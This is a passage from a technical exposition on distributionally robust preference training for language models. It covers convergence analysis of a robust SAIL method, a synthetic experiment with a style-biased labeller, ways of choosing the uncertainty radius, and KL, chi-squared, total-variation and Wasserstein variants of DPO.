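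4. It moves the parameters by −η(g_SAIL + ρβ g_R), where g_SAIL and g_R are the two averages.
5. If the new parameters lie outside the permitted set, it replaces them with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.

At the end, the algorithm picks one of the parameter vectors θ₀, …, θ_{T−1} at random and returns it.

For a single pair, let h be the log-ratio score, d the difference between the two feature vectors, and ℓ the loss after the labeller's verdict. A subscript w means that the preferred response comes first. The two estimates are

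$$g_{\mathrm{SAIL}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h_w)\,d_w + \ell\, S, \qquad g_R = \mathrm{sign}(h)\,d + |h|\,S,$$

$$\text{where}\quad S = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x).$$

In each estimate, the direct term measures how the loss or the score changes on this pair. The term with S corrects for the policy's influence on which pairs it generates. For a log-linear policy, the gradient of a response's log-probability is its feature vector minus the policy's average feature vector, so S is easy to compute when there are few candidate responses. Estimating the gradient of R requires no labels, so developers could use many extra unlabelled pairs to estimate it.

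The earlier example with two responses shows how noisy the SAIL estimate is. Suppose the first response has feature 1 and the second has feature 0, β = 0.1, and the labeller prefers the first response with probability 0.7. At θ = 1, the policy chooses the first response 73% of the time.

| Sampled pair and verdict | Probability | SAIL estimate | SAIL estimate with ℓ − log 2 in place of ℓ | Estimate for R |
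|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response twice | 0.534 | 0.373 | 0 | 0 |
| Second response twice | 0.072 | −1.013 | 0 | 0 |
| Different, labeller picks first | 0.275 | −0.345 | −0.025 | 0.538 |
| Different, labeller picks second | 0.118 | −0.292 | 0.029 | 0.538 |
| Average | | −0.0035 | −0.0035 | 0.212 |

The true gradient of the SAIL loss is −0.0035, but the individual estimates are about a hundred times larger. Even a pair of identical responses, which carries no information about preferences, produces a large estimate. It takes about 15,900 comparisons to make the standard error as small as the gradient. Subtracting log 2 from the loss in the correction term reduces this number to 21 and leaves the average estimate unchanged, because S averages to zero. Such baselines are routine in reinforcement learning, but Li and colleagues' estimator does not use one.

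### What the assumptions are for

| Assumption | Purpose in the proof |
|---|---|
| The policy is log-linear | Makes h linear in the parameters, so \|h\| is convex for any fixed pair |
| The set of responses is finite | Turns averages into finite sums, which can be differentiated term by term |
| No feature vector is longer than B | Limits the length of d to 2B and of S to 4B |
| The permitted parameters form a closed convex set within distance D of the reference | Limits \|h\| to 2DB and makes the projection well defined |
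| The SAIL loss has a Lipschitz gradient | Limits how sharply the SAIL loss can curve |

The number of responses does not appear in any of the constants, so the finite set can be very large. Li and colleagues also assume that the robust loss is bounded below, which always holds because neither the SAIL loss nor R can be negative.

A function f is *κ-weakly convex* if f(θ) + (κ/2)‖θ‖² is convex. It may curve downwards, but no more sharply than a parabola with second derivative −κ. To find such a κ for R, Li and colleagues first replace |h| with a smooth approximation, √(h² + s²), so that second derivatives exist. Differentiating twice gives the average of four terms:

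- the curvature of the smoothed |h| on a fixed pair, which is never negative;
- the cross terms, sign(h)(S dᵀ + d Sᵀ) in the limit, which contribute at least −2 · 4B · 2B = −16B² in any direction;
- |h| S Sᵀ, which is never negative;
- |h| ∇S, which contributes at least −2DB · 2B² = −4DB³.

The last bound holds because ∇S is minus twice the covariance matrix of the features, which has no eigenvalue above B². Adding the terms and letting s shrink to zero gives

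$$\kappa_R \le 16B^2 + 4DB^3.$$

With B = 1 and D = 10, the bound is 56. The robust loss multiplies R by ρβ, so for ρ = 0.075 and β = 0.1 the penalty contributes only 0.42. The bound is also loose, since the second derivative of R never falls below −0.44 in the two-response example.

Li and colleagues set κ = L_SAIL + ρβκ_R, where L_SAIL is a Lipschitz constant for the SAIL loss that they assume without deriving it or giving its value. The convergence proof needs only the weak convexity of the SAIL loss, which follows from the same argument as for R. Subtracting the smallest possible loss on a pair, which is a constant, does not affect curvature and leaves a quantity between 0 and 2βDB. The gradient of this quantity on a fixed pair has norm at most 2βB. Both negative contributions to the curvature are then β times those for R, so the SAIL loss is weakly convex with constant βκ_R, or 5.6 in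 the example. The robust loss therefore has κ = 5.6 + 0.42 = 6.02, with no separate smoothness assumption.

### The Moreau envelope and the proximal point

For a smooth loss, the length of the gradient measures how close a point is to being stationary. That fails for a loss with kinks, as the function |θ| shows. Its minimum is at zero, but its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere else. Gradient descent that starts at 0.05 with a step size of 0.1 jumps to −0.05, then back to 0.05, and so on. It stays close to the minimum while the slope never shrinks. In *Complexity of finding near-stationary points of convex functions stochastically*, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018) put the difficulty more strongly: in nonsmooth optimization, methods that rely on subgradients cannot in general find points where the subgradient is small. (A subgradient is a generalized gradient that also exists at kinks.)

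The *Moreau envelope* is a smoothed version of the loss. Let F be the robust loss inside the permitted set and infinite outside it. For a constant μ > 0, the envelope at θ is

$$F_\mu(\theta) = \min_u \Big\{ F(u) + \frac{1}{2\mu}\|u-\theta\|^2 \Big\}.$$

The point u that attains the minimum is the *proximal point*, θ̂. It is the best place to move to when a move costs its squared length divided by 2μ. If μ is below 1/κ, this cost outweighs the downward curvature of F, so there is exactly one proximal point and the envelope has a gradient everywhere:

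$$\nabla F_\mu(\theta) = \frac{\theta-\hat\theta}{\mu}.$$

For the function |θ| with μ = 1, the proximal point of any θ between −1 and 1 is zero, so the envelope there is θ²/2, a smooth curve with the same minimum. At θ = 0.05, the gradient of the envelope is 0.05, while the slope of the original function is 1.

When the envelope gradient is small, θ is close to θ̂, since the distance between them is μ times the gradient's norm. The point θ̂ is also nearly stationary, because F has a subgradient there whose norm is at most that of the envelope gradient. But θ itself may not be nearly stationary. Li and colleagues use the function |θ| to prove that no constant multiple of the envelope gradient's norm can bound the slope at θ for all such functions.

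The distinction matters for the robust loss because every kink of R passes through the reference policy, where all scores are zero. When the penalty keeps the policy at the reference, the minimum lies on all the kinks at once. In the two-response example with a labeller's preference of 0.55 and a radius of 0.075, the slope just to the right of the reference is 0.00125, and it does not shrink to zero as the policy approaches the reference.

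### The convergence theorem

The proof treats R-SCGD as approximate gradient descent on the envelope, although the algorithm never computes the envelope or a proximal point. Let G² be an upper bound on the mean squared length of the combined gradient estimate. With μ = 1/(2κ), one step satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F_\mu(\theta_{t+1})\big] \le F_\mu(\theta_t) - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\|\nabla F_\mu(\theta_t)\|^2 + 2\kappa\,\eta^2 G^2.$$

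The negative term is the progress from moving downhill on average, and the positive term is the damage from noise and from taking a step of finite length. Projection does no harm because it never raises the envelope. Adding the inequalities for all T steps cancels the intermediate values of F_μ, which leaves a bound on the average squared gradient over the run. A randomly chosen step has that average as its expected value, so the algorithm returns a random iterate and not the last one:

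$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F_\mu(\theta_{\mathrm{out}})\|^2 \le \frac{2\Delta}{\eta T} + 4\kappa\,\eta\, G^2.$$

Here Δ is the gap between the starting value of the envelope and the lowest possible loss. A small step size makes the first term large, and a large one makes the second term large. The best choice is η = √(Δ/(2κG²T)), which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F_\mu(\theta_{\mathrm{out}})\|^2 \le \sqrt{\frac{32\,\kappa\, G^2 \Delta}{T}}.$$

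Therefore, T = 32κG²Δ/ε² steps are enough to bring the expected squared gradient below ε. If training starts at the reference policy, the robust loss starts at log 2 and can't fall below zero, so Δ is at most 0.693. With B = 1, D = 10, β = 0.1, ρ = 0.075 and one comparison per step, Li and colleagues' formula gives G² = 966. With κ = 6.02, the bound is then about 129,000/ε² steps.

| Squared envelope gradient, ε | Envelope gradient | Sufficient number of comparisons |
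|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 320 million |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 13 trillion |

The reference policy always satisfies the condition in the first row. At that policy, the correction terms average to zero and the direct terms average to a vector of length at most βB/√2 = 0.071. The envelope gradient is at most twice as long, so its squared length is at most 0.02. In this example, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing that the reference policy doesn't already satisfy until training has used 320 million comparisons.

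The figure of 320 million is partly due to loose inequalities. No single gradient estimate can be longer than 11.6, so G² could be 134 instead of 966, which reduces the figure to about 45 million. Larger batches lower G² by at most half, so the bound on the total number of comparisons grows almost in proportion to the batch size, though developers can process a batch in parallel.

The radius ρ has little effect on the bound. Setting it to 0, with everything else the same, lowers the required number of comparisons by only 7%.

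### Reading the headline rate

Li and colleagues summarize the result as an oracle complexity of Õ(ε⁻²) gradient samples, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Here ε limits the *squared* length of the envelope gradient, whereas most of the optimization literature limits the length itself. If δ is the limit on the length, then ε = δ² and the same result becomes Õ(δ⁻⁴). Reducing the gradient tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as many comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

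Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate $O(k^{-1/4})$ on weakly convex functions*, had already proved that the length of the envelope gradient falls as k^(−1/4) after k steps, so the number of steps needed to reach length δ also grows as δ⁻⁴. For μ = 1/(2κ), their bound is 16κG²Δ/δ⁴ steps, half of Li and colleagues' bound. Their proof compares the next iterate directly with the old proximal point instead of relying on the smoothness of the envelope. Li and colleagues add the proof that the robust loss meets the conditions of such a theorem even though the policy generates its own data.

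The headline rate is much worse than the rate for convex losses, which does not apply here because the robust loss is not convex. For convex losses, Davis and Drusvyatskiy report that a more elaborate method can find a point with an envelope gradient of length δ after about δ⁻² samples, up to logarithmic factors.

### Whether a better algorithm could be faster

In *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions*, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018) left open whether methods that exploit extra structure could improve on δ⁻⁴ steps for nonsmooth weakly convex problems. Li and Pan (2026) proved in *Optimal Oracle Complexity for Weakly Convex Optimization* that no method using only function values and subgradients can do so on the whole class, even if the subgradients are exact and the method is randomized. For smooth losses with exact gradients, δ⁻² steps are enough. The extra factor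 of δ⁻² therefore comes from nonsmoothness and would remain even if the labels had no noise.

The proof constructs a function whose parameters form a long chain of blocks. Each query reveals at most a few new parameters, and each later block becomes active only after the algorithm has made enough progress on the one before it. An algorithm that has not worked through most of the chain cannot be near a stationary point. The number of parameters in these functions grows as δ⁻⁴, so the result doesn't rule out a faster method for a policy with a small, fixed number of parameters.

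The upper and lower bounds depend on κ, G, Δ and δ in the same way, but their numerical constants differ greatly. The constant is 16 in Davis and Drusvyatskiy's upper bound and 2⁻²⁹ in Li and Pan's lower bound, which is more than eight billion times smaller. The lower bound therefore shows how the required number of comparisons grows as the tolerance shrinks, but not that any particular training run needs millions of them.

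Setting ρ = 0 removes the penalty and gives a convergence guarantee for plain SAIL. The assumption of a Lipschitz gradient is useful here because it ensures that a small envelope gradient implies a small ordinary gradient, at least away from the boundary of the permitted set. The returned policy is then nearly stationary itself. The general rate does not improve, however, because Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that δ⁻⁴ samples are necessary for smooth losses when the gradients are noisy. Roughly, descent takes δ⁻² steps, and estimating a gradient of length δ takes δ⁻² samples per step.

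Arjevani and colleagues also show that δ⁻³ is the best possible rate when the gradient estimates vary smoothly with the parameters and an algorithm can evaluate the same random sample at two parameter vectors. Developers could in principle meet these conditions for plain SAIL by sampling from the reference policy and reweighting each pair by its probability under the current policy. But the weights can be as large as e^(4DB), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ when DB = 10, so the improvement would probably be useless. The smoothness condition fails when the penalty is present, because the sign of h jumps at every kink.

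### Refining the returned policy

Since the guarantee concerns the proximal point and not the returned policy, Li and colleagues suggest an optional final stage that moves towards the proximal point. Starting from θ_out, developers run more projected gradient steps on

$$\Psi(\theta) = F(\theta) + \frac{1}{2\mu}\|\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{out}}\|^2.$$

The extra term makes Ψ strongly convex, so it has a single minimum, at θ̂. Suppose the stage ends at a point θ̄ where Ψ has a subgradient no longer than r. Li and colleagues show that F then has a subgradient at θ̄ no longer than

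$$\|\nabla F_\mu(\theta_{\mathrm{out}})\| + r + \frac{1}{\mu}\|\bar\theta-\hat\theta\|.$$

With μ = 1/(2κ) and κ = 6.02, an error in locating θ̂ counts twelvefold.

This certificate can fail near a kink, the same problem that made the envelope necessary. Suppose F(θ) = |θ|, μ = 1 and θ_out = 0.01, which puts the proximal point at zero. If the final stage reaches 0.001, it has covered nine-tenths of the distance to the proximal point, but the slope of Ψ there is still 1 + (0.001 − 0.01) = 0.991. Ordinary subgradient steps will hover around the kink, and r will stay close to 1. Li and colleagues propose stopping when r is small. This works only if the proximal point is away from the kinks or the final stage lands on them exactly. When the likely answer is the reference policy, developers can use the condition from the previous section to test directly whether that policy is stationary.

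### Stationary points that developers would not want

The theorem does not guarantee a global minimum, and a stationary point can be a bad policy even when the labeller is perfect. In the two-response example with p = 0.7, β = 0.1 and no penalty, the SAIL loss has a peak near θ = −1.6. Suppose training resumes from a model at θ = −2, which gives the better response 12% of the time. From there, the loss falls as θ decreases, because the policy produces fewer pairs in which its mistake shows. Gradient descent with small steps and little noise therefore moves towards the edge of the permitted set. If D = 10, it ends at θ = −10, where the policy gives the better response about five times in 100,000. That point is stationary for the constrained problem, so the theorem's guarantee covers it.

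Convergence also does not bound the distance from the ideal policy. R-SCGD queries only the nominal oracle and targets the robust loss for the radius the developers chose. Even with a perfect labeller and no penalty, the global minimum in this example is far from the KL-regularized optimum. Bounding the value a policy loses under the ideal oracle requires a different analysis, based on regret.

The guarantee does not extend to transformers, because their scores are not linear in the parameters. Li and colleagues point out that S then involves gradients through whole sequences of tokens. The limits of 2B, 4B and 2DB no longer follow from bounded features, so the proof gives no value for κ or G. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the global limits with conditions that need to hold only near the parameters reached during training, but leave this to future work.

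## The controlled experiment and the choice of radius

Li and colleagues test the robust loss on a small synthetic problem in which they know the ideal oracle and can calculate every loss exactly. Each prompt has 12 fixed candidate responses, and the policy is a seven-parameter log-linear distribution over them. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, supplied the candidates and the reference policy's scores. Li and colleagues did not train or evaluate that model, so the experiment tests only the loss function. Each run takes less than a minute on one GPU.

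### A labeller biased towards style

The ideal oracle follows the Bradley–Terry model with a synthetic reward. The nominal oracle adds a bias:

$$p_{\mathrm{nom}}(z) = p_{\mathrm{id}}(z) + \rho_{\mathrm{mis}}\, b(z).$$

The bias b depends on a style score, a combination of the features orthogonal to the true reward direction. If the response with the higher style score also has the higher reward, b is zero. If style and reward conflict, b shifts the preference towards the response with the higher style score. The size of b is the gap between the two style scores divided by the largest such gap among the prompt's candidates, so it never exceeds 1 and no preference probability is off by more than ρ_mis.

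Suppose the ideal oracle prefers A to B with probability 0.60, and B's style score is higher by half the largest gap. With ρ_mis = 0.075, the nominal oracle prefers A with probability 0.60 − 0.0375 = 0.5625. Most errors are smaller than 0.0375. If style scores were normally distributed and unrelated to reward, two candidates' scores would differ on average by about 35% of the largest gap, and style and reward would favour different candidates in about half the pairs. The average error would then be about 0.013.

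Li and colleagues use three values of the true error radius ρ_mis (0.05, 0.075 and 0.10), with ten random seeds for each. On every seed they train plain SAIL and robust SAIL on the same biased labels. Robust SAIL adds the penalty ρ_alg β R, where β = 0.1 and the training radius ρ_alg is q times ρ_mis. They try several values of q up to 1, and the main results use q = 1.

### The path from the ideal to the worst oracle

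To test a trained policy, Li and colleagues find which labeller within ρ_mis of the nominal oracle gives the policy the highest loss. They then interpolate between the ideal oracle and this worst one, setting each preference probability to (1 − α) times the ideal value plus α times the worst value.

In the example, if the policy favours A, the worst labeller prefers A with probability 0.5625 − 0.075 = 0.4875. A quarter of the way along the path, the probability is 0.572. If the policy favours B, the worst labeller prefers A with probability 0.6375. The worst labeller can be as far as 2ρ_mis from the ideal one, because the bias and the adversary's error can add.

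The loss is linear in α, so its values at the two endpoints determine it everywhere. Li and colleagues also report a *high-stress average*, the mean loss over α = 0.5, 0.6, …, 1.

### Results at a radius of 0.075

The first row of this table is a calculation that the paper does not include. The reference policy scores zero on every pair, so its loss is log 2, or 0.6931, under every labeller. The last row is a baseline with a KL penalty in place of R.

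| Policy | Ideal loss | R | Worst-case loss | High-stress average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, untrained | 0.6931 | 0 | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |
| Plain SAIL | 0.6923 | 0.4928 | 0.6960 | 0.6951 |
| Robust SAIL, q = 1 | 0.6931 | 0.0025 | 0.6932 | 0.6932 |
| SAIL with KL penalty | 0.6930 | 0.0385 | 0.6933 | 0.6932 |

Robust SAIL has an ideal loss 0.0008 higher than plain SAIL's and a worst-case loss 0.0028 lower. Its loss is lower once the evaluating oracle is more than about 23% of the way from the ideal to the worst. Its worst-case loss, high-stress average and R are lower than plain SAIL's on all ten seeds.

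The untrained reference policy does at least as well as robust SAIL on every measure in the table. With q = 1, robust SAIL minimizes the worst-case loss itself in training, yet its loss on the test prompts is very slightly higher than the reference policy's. The reference policy would also produce the crossing at 23%, because plain SAIL's loss rises by 0.0037 along the path and passes log 2 after the first 0.00085, which is 23% of the way.

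At the full radius, robust SAIL appears to have learned almost nothing, probably because the penalty's thresholding effect kept the policy at the reference. A policy that nearly always gives the same response would also have a small R, but training that starts at the reference would have to pass through higher losses to reach it.

The usable signal appears to have been weak, judging by plain SAIL's figures. Its worst-case loss at any radius ρ is its loss under the nominal oracle plus ρβR. At ρ = 0.075, the penalty term is 0.075 × 0.1 × 0.4928 = 0.0037, which leaves a nominal loss of 0.6923. The worst-case loss reaches log 2, the reference policy's loss, when ρ is 0.00085/0.0493, or about 0.017. Plain SAIL therefore beats the reference policy under every labeller within 0.017 of the nominal one, but not under every labeller within 0.05, the smallest error radius in the experiment.

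The same subtraction shows that the style bias had little effect on the loss at this radius. Plain SAIL's nominal and ideal losses agree to within about 0.0001, so nearly all of the rise to 0.6960 comes from the hypothetical adversary. Training on the biased labels still gave a lower loss under the ideal oracle than robust training did.

Li and colleagues also evaluate both policies against one shared adversary, the worst labeller for plain SAIL. Robust SAIL again has the lower loss under high stress. This is a weak check because a policy with scores near zero has a loss near log 2 against any labeller.

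Pointwise robustness need not reduce performance this much. Wu, Qian and Liu (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, apply a related correction to rankings of several responses and report that it largely preserves performance on clean labels when language models are trained offline.

### Results at the other radii

The next table gives the figure for robust SAIL minus that for plain SAIL. The entries marked "about" are calculated from the high-stress average and the crossing point, which together determine both ends of a straight line.

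| True error radius | Ideal loss | R | Worst-case loss | High-stress average | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about +0.0011 | −0.4931 | about −0.0016 | −0.0009 | 42% |
| 0.075 | +0.0008 | −0.4904 | −0.0028 | −0.0019 | 23% |
| 0.10 | about +0.0004 | −0.5144 | about −0.0041 | −0.0030 | 9% |

Robust SAIL again beats plain SAIL on all ten seeds at each radius. The crossing comes earlier as the radius grows, partly because the adversary is stronger. Plain SAIL also learns less of value from a more biased labeller, so robust SAIL gives up less by comparison.

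At 0.10, the style bias has a visible effect. Plain SAIL's loss is about 0.0010 below log 2 under the nominal oracle but only about 0.0004 below it under the ideal one, so more than half of the apparent improvement is an artefact of the bias. Robust training should prevent this kind of harm, and a method that removed the artefact but kept the real improvement of 0.0004 would be a clear success. Robust SAIL at full radius loses the real improvement along with the artefact.

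### The KL baseline

The KL baseline adds η times KL(π ‖ π_ref) to the SAIL loss. Li and colleagues choose η = 0.1 based on the high-stress average on validation data. Compared with robust SAIL, the resulting policy has a worst-case loss that is 0.0001 higher and an ideal loss that is 0.0001 lower.

It is also close to the reference policy. If training ended with a lower objective than at the reference, then 0.1 times the divergence is at most the gap between log 2 and the policy's nominal loss. That gap is less than 0.0002, so the divergence is below about 0.002.

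Li and colleagues acknowledge that strong KL smoothing can approximate their method in this benchmark. They claim that their penalty differs because it comes from the worst-case objective and directly controls R. These differences help with interpretation, but the experiment shows no practical advantage from them. Developers who train with a KL penalty can also keep most of that interpretation, because the formula for the worst-case loss applies to any policy, however they trained it.

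### Two selection rules, forty-fold apart

Li and colleagues first choose q by the high-stress average on validation data. This selects q = 1 at all three error radii, as does the validation worst-case loss. The worst-case loss was almost certain to select q = 1, because training with q = 1 minimises that loss. Plain SAIL was not among the candidates, though it would have scored worse under either criterion. Neither criterion penalises a policy for learning nothing, so both rank the reference policy above any trained policy whose loss under stress exceeds log 2.

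The other rule picks the largest q whose policy earns an average true reward within a set tolerance of plain SAIL's. At an error radius of 0.075 and a tolerance of 0.001, it picks q = 0.025, which makes the training radius one fortieth of the error radius, or about 0.0019. That covers a labeller who reports 0.698 where the ideal is 0.70, but the bias in the experiment can be 40 times the training radius.

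Both rules depend on information that developers lack. The first requires the true error radius, and the high-stress average also requires the ideal oracle. The second requires the true reward. Li and colleagues describe the choice of q = 1 as a calibration result, not a rule for deployment, and they say that the choice of radius depends on risk tolerance, which the robust objective does not determine.

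### When the true error is unknown

For real applications, Li and colleagues suggest tuning the radius by robust validation performance, annotator disagreement or the domain's risk tolerance. Using validation performance has the problem just described, because someone must first decide how much stress to apply.

**Annotator disagreement.** Disagreement is cheap to measure, and Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, build it into the uncertainty set. If a share q of the votes (a new use of the letter) goes to the first response, they allow the preference probability to be off by

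$$\sqrt{r\,q(1-q)},$$

where r is a constant that developers choose. With r = 0.0225, the allowed error is 0.075 for an even split, 0.045 for a 90% majority and 0.015 for a 99% majority. The allowance fits the limits on probabilities much better than a uniform radius does, and it lets the policy learn strong preferences with little penalty.

When the votes are unanimous, however, the allowance is zero. The method therefore misses a bias that all labellers share, especially where that bias is strongest. A single yes-or-no label also counts as unanimous, so Kim, Verma and colleagues treat it as ground truth unless developers first smooth it, for example by replacing 1 with 0.95. Conversely, if two responses are equally good, ideal labellers would split evenly, and the method would make its largest allowance for error even though there is none.

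**Audited samples.** Developers can pay trusted experts to judge a sample of comparisons and measure the nominal oracle's errors against their verdicts. This can reveal a shared bias if the experts don't have it too. But choosing the radius of the pointwise set requires knowing the largest error on any comparison, and a sample only gives averages and quantiles. Even for a single comparison, estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 independent verdicts.

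Developers could set the radius at a high quantile of the observed errors, as *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) does for forecasts. A 95% quantile leaves one comparison in twenty outside the set. Even if developers audit 300 random comparisons and find no error above the radius, they can be 95% confident only that such errors affect no more than 1% of comparisons.

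Another option is to check the guarantee on average loss rather than on each comparison. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects the radius in a procurement problem by how often the worst-case objective covers the outcomes in held-out batches. If no radius on the initial list reaches the target coverage, the procedure keeps doubling the largest one. Without this step, a list whose largest radius shrinks as data accumulate could exclude the radius needed for a persistent model error, such as misspecified labels.

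For preference training, the corresponding test is whether the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss under the experts' labels. To pass it, plain SAIL in the experiment above would need a radius of at most about 0.002 when the true error radius is 0.075, and at most about 0.012 when it is 0.10. Errors on different comparisons partly cancel in the average, so this test permits far more learning than a bound on the largest error. However, it does not protect a particular topic on which the labeller is badly wrong.

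Because online training changes which responses the policy gives, developers would also need to repeat any audit on its current output.

**Risk tolerance.** The last approach is to let people choose the radius. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026), which treats alignment as a game against an adversary who chooses the preferences, domain experts or users generally set the radius to reflect how much uncertainty they want to consider. They can take the stakes into account, which neither disagreement nor an audit measures. But the radius they choose may be unrelated to the labeller's actual errors, and it combines a judgement about how wrong the labeller might be with a separate one about how much performance is worth giving up for protection.

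A given radius also means different things in different methods. The set in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* uses a KL divergence and links all the comparisons, so a radius of 0.01 there is not an error of one percentage point. For a single even comparison, a KL divergence of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about seven percentage points. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the shifts a method protects against depend on the form of the set as well as its radius.

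The radius can also vary across the data. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) gives each group in the data its own radius for label errors, separate from the radius for changes in the prompts. Developers who have audited a labeller on several topics could similarly set a radius for each topic. Whatever radius they choose, they can compare the trained policy's worst-case loss with log 2 before using the policy. This comparison needs only the nominal oracle, and in this experiment it would have shown that none of the three trained policies improved on the reference at the full radius.

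## Other worst-case methods and their results on language models

Most other worst-case methods for preference training let the adversary change the whole distribution of prompts, responses and labels, mainly to protect against a change of users. Junkang Wu and colleagues released an early example, Dr. DPO, in 2024. It puts a KL ball around the training data to limit the harm from noisy comparisons.

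### Four kinds of ball

Let P₀ be the distribution of training examples, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label. A ball of radius ρ around P₀ contains every distribution P whose distance from P₀ is at most ρ.

| Ball | Distance of P from P₀ | What the adversary can do |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | Average of log(P/P₀) under P | Reweight examples that P₀ contains |
| Chi-squared | Average of (P/P₀ − 1)² under P₀ | Reweight examples that P₀ contains |
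| Total variation | Half the total absolute difference between P and P₀ | Move a share ρ of the probability anywhere |
| Wasserstein | Least average cost of moving probability to turn P₀ into P | Alter the examples themselves |

In practice, P₀ is the dataset, so an adversary limited to a KL or chi-squared ball around P₀ can reweight examples but cannot add a prompt or reverse a label.

*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Wasserstein distance stays informative when two distributions have no examples in common, whereas the KL divergence is then infinite or undefined. Developers must choose how to measure the distance between individual examples, and that choice determines which changes the adversary can make. If any two different examples are a distance of 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance.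 For a single yes-or-no label, both then reduce to the pointwise distance |p − q|.

### Reweighting four comparisons

Suppose a batch contains four comparisons with DPO losses of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.3. Their average is 0.7. For a KL ball, the worst-case loss is

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau\rho+\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]\Big\}.$$

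The adversary weights each example in proportion to e^(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the example's loss and τ is a temperature, so examples with high losses count for more. A lower temperature strengthens this effect and corresponds to a larger radius.

| Loss | Weight in ordinary training | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.08 | under 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.12 | under 0.001 |
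| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| 1.3 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Weighted average loss | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| KL divergence from equal weights | 0 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 1.37 |

For a chi-squared ball, the worst case requires a search over one number, u:

$$\min_u\Big\{u+\sqrt{(1+\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[(\ell-u)_+^2\big]}\Big\},$$

where (ℓ − u)₊ is ℓ − u if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the radius is small enough that no weight falls to zero, the result simplifies to the average loss plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the losses. With ρ = 0.25, the four comparisons have a worst-case loss of 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.374 = 0.89, and their weights are 0.12, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.45. The weights rise in a straight line with the loss, so a single extreme loss dominates less easily than under the exponential weights of a KL ball.

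With a total-variation ball of radius 0.10, an adversary limited to these four examples moves 0.10 of the weight from the smallest loss to the largest, which raises the average loss from 0.70 to 0.80. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic applied total-variation sets to both DPO and two-step RLHF in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) and proved that their algorithms converge in terms of the training loss.

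### What reweighting does to wrong labels

Reweighting treats a high-loss comparison the same way whether its loss is high because it represents a neglected group of users or because its label is wrong. Suppose one response is always better, the labeller picks the worse one 10% of the time, and the policy's implied preference for the better response has reached 0.9. The loss is 0.105 on a correct label and 2.303 on a wrong one. With τ = 1, a wrong label then gets nine times the weight of a correct one, so the wrong labels carry half the total weight.

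For one pair that training keeps presenting, the outcome has a simple formula. Let s = βh, and let p be the labeller's probability of picking the first response. Training under the KL weights stops when the pulls of the two verdicts balance:

$$p\,\frac{\sigma(-s)}{\sigma(s)^{1/\tau}}=(1-p)\,\frac{\sigma(s)}{\sigma(-s)^{1/\tau}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Ordinary DPO gives the same formula without the factor τ/(1 + τ). With τ = 1, KL reweighting changes a preference of 0.90 to 0.75. Unlike the sensitivity penalty, it never erases a weak preference. Its effect here is the same as that of DPO with β multiplied by (1 + τ)/τ, a factor of 21 when τ = 0.05. Some of its benefit may therefore come from holding the policy closer to the reference, and a comparison with DPO at a larger β would test this.

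Reweighting does not protect against a bias that determines every label. If a labeller always prefers the longer answer, the dataset has no labels favouring the shorter one to upweight. If the labeller sometimes prefers the shorter answer, those minority labels have high losses once the policy has learned the bias, and giving them extra weight counteracts the bias.

### The Wasserstein ball as a gradient penalty

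A Wasserstein adversary can change the examples slightly instead of reweighting them. Treat each example as a point z in a continuous space. Moving it a short distance in the worst direction raises its loss by about that distance times ‖∇_zℓ‖, the length of the loss gradient with respect to the example. In the Wasserstein ball of order 2, the root-mean-square distance moved can be at most ρ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the adversary does best to move each point in proportion to its gradient, which gives a worst-case loss of about

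$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_z\ell\|^2}.$$

For DPO, the gradient norm is βσ(−βh)‖∇_z h‖, where h is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The penalty is therefore large when the policy scores the rejected response higher and a small change to the text would change h substantially.

This penalty does not account for wrong labels, even though the ball allows them. Labels are discrete, so they cannot change by a small amount. If reversing a label counts as a distance of 1, an order-2 ball of radius ρ lets the adversary reverse at most a share ρ² of the labels, or one in 10,000 when ρ = 0.01. The resulting rise in loss is proportional to ρ², so an approximation that keeps only terms proportional to ρ omits it.

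*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) turns these ideas into two offline methods. Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) adds the gradient penalty to the DPO loss, and Kullback–Leibler DPO (KLDPO) applies the exponential weights.

### How much data the robust methods need

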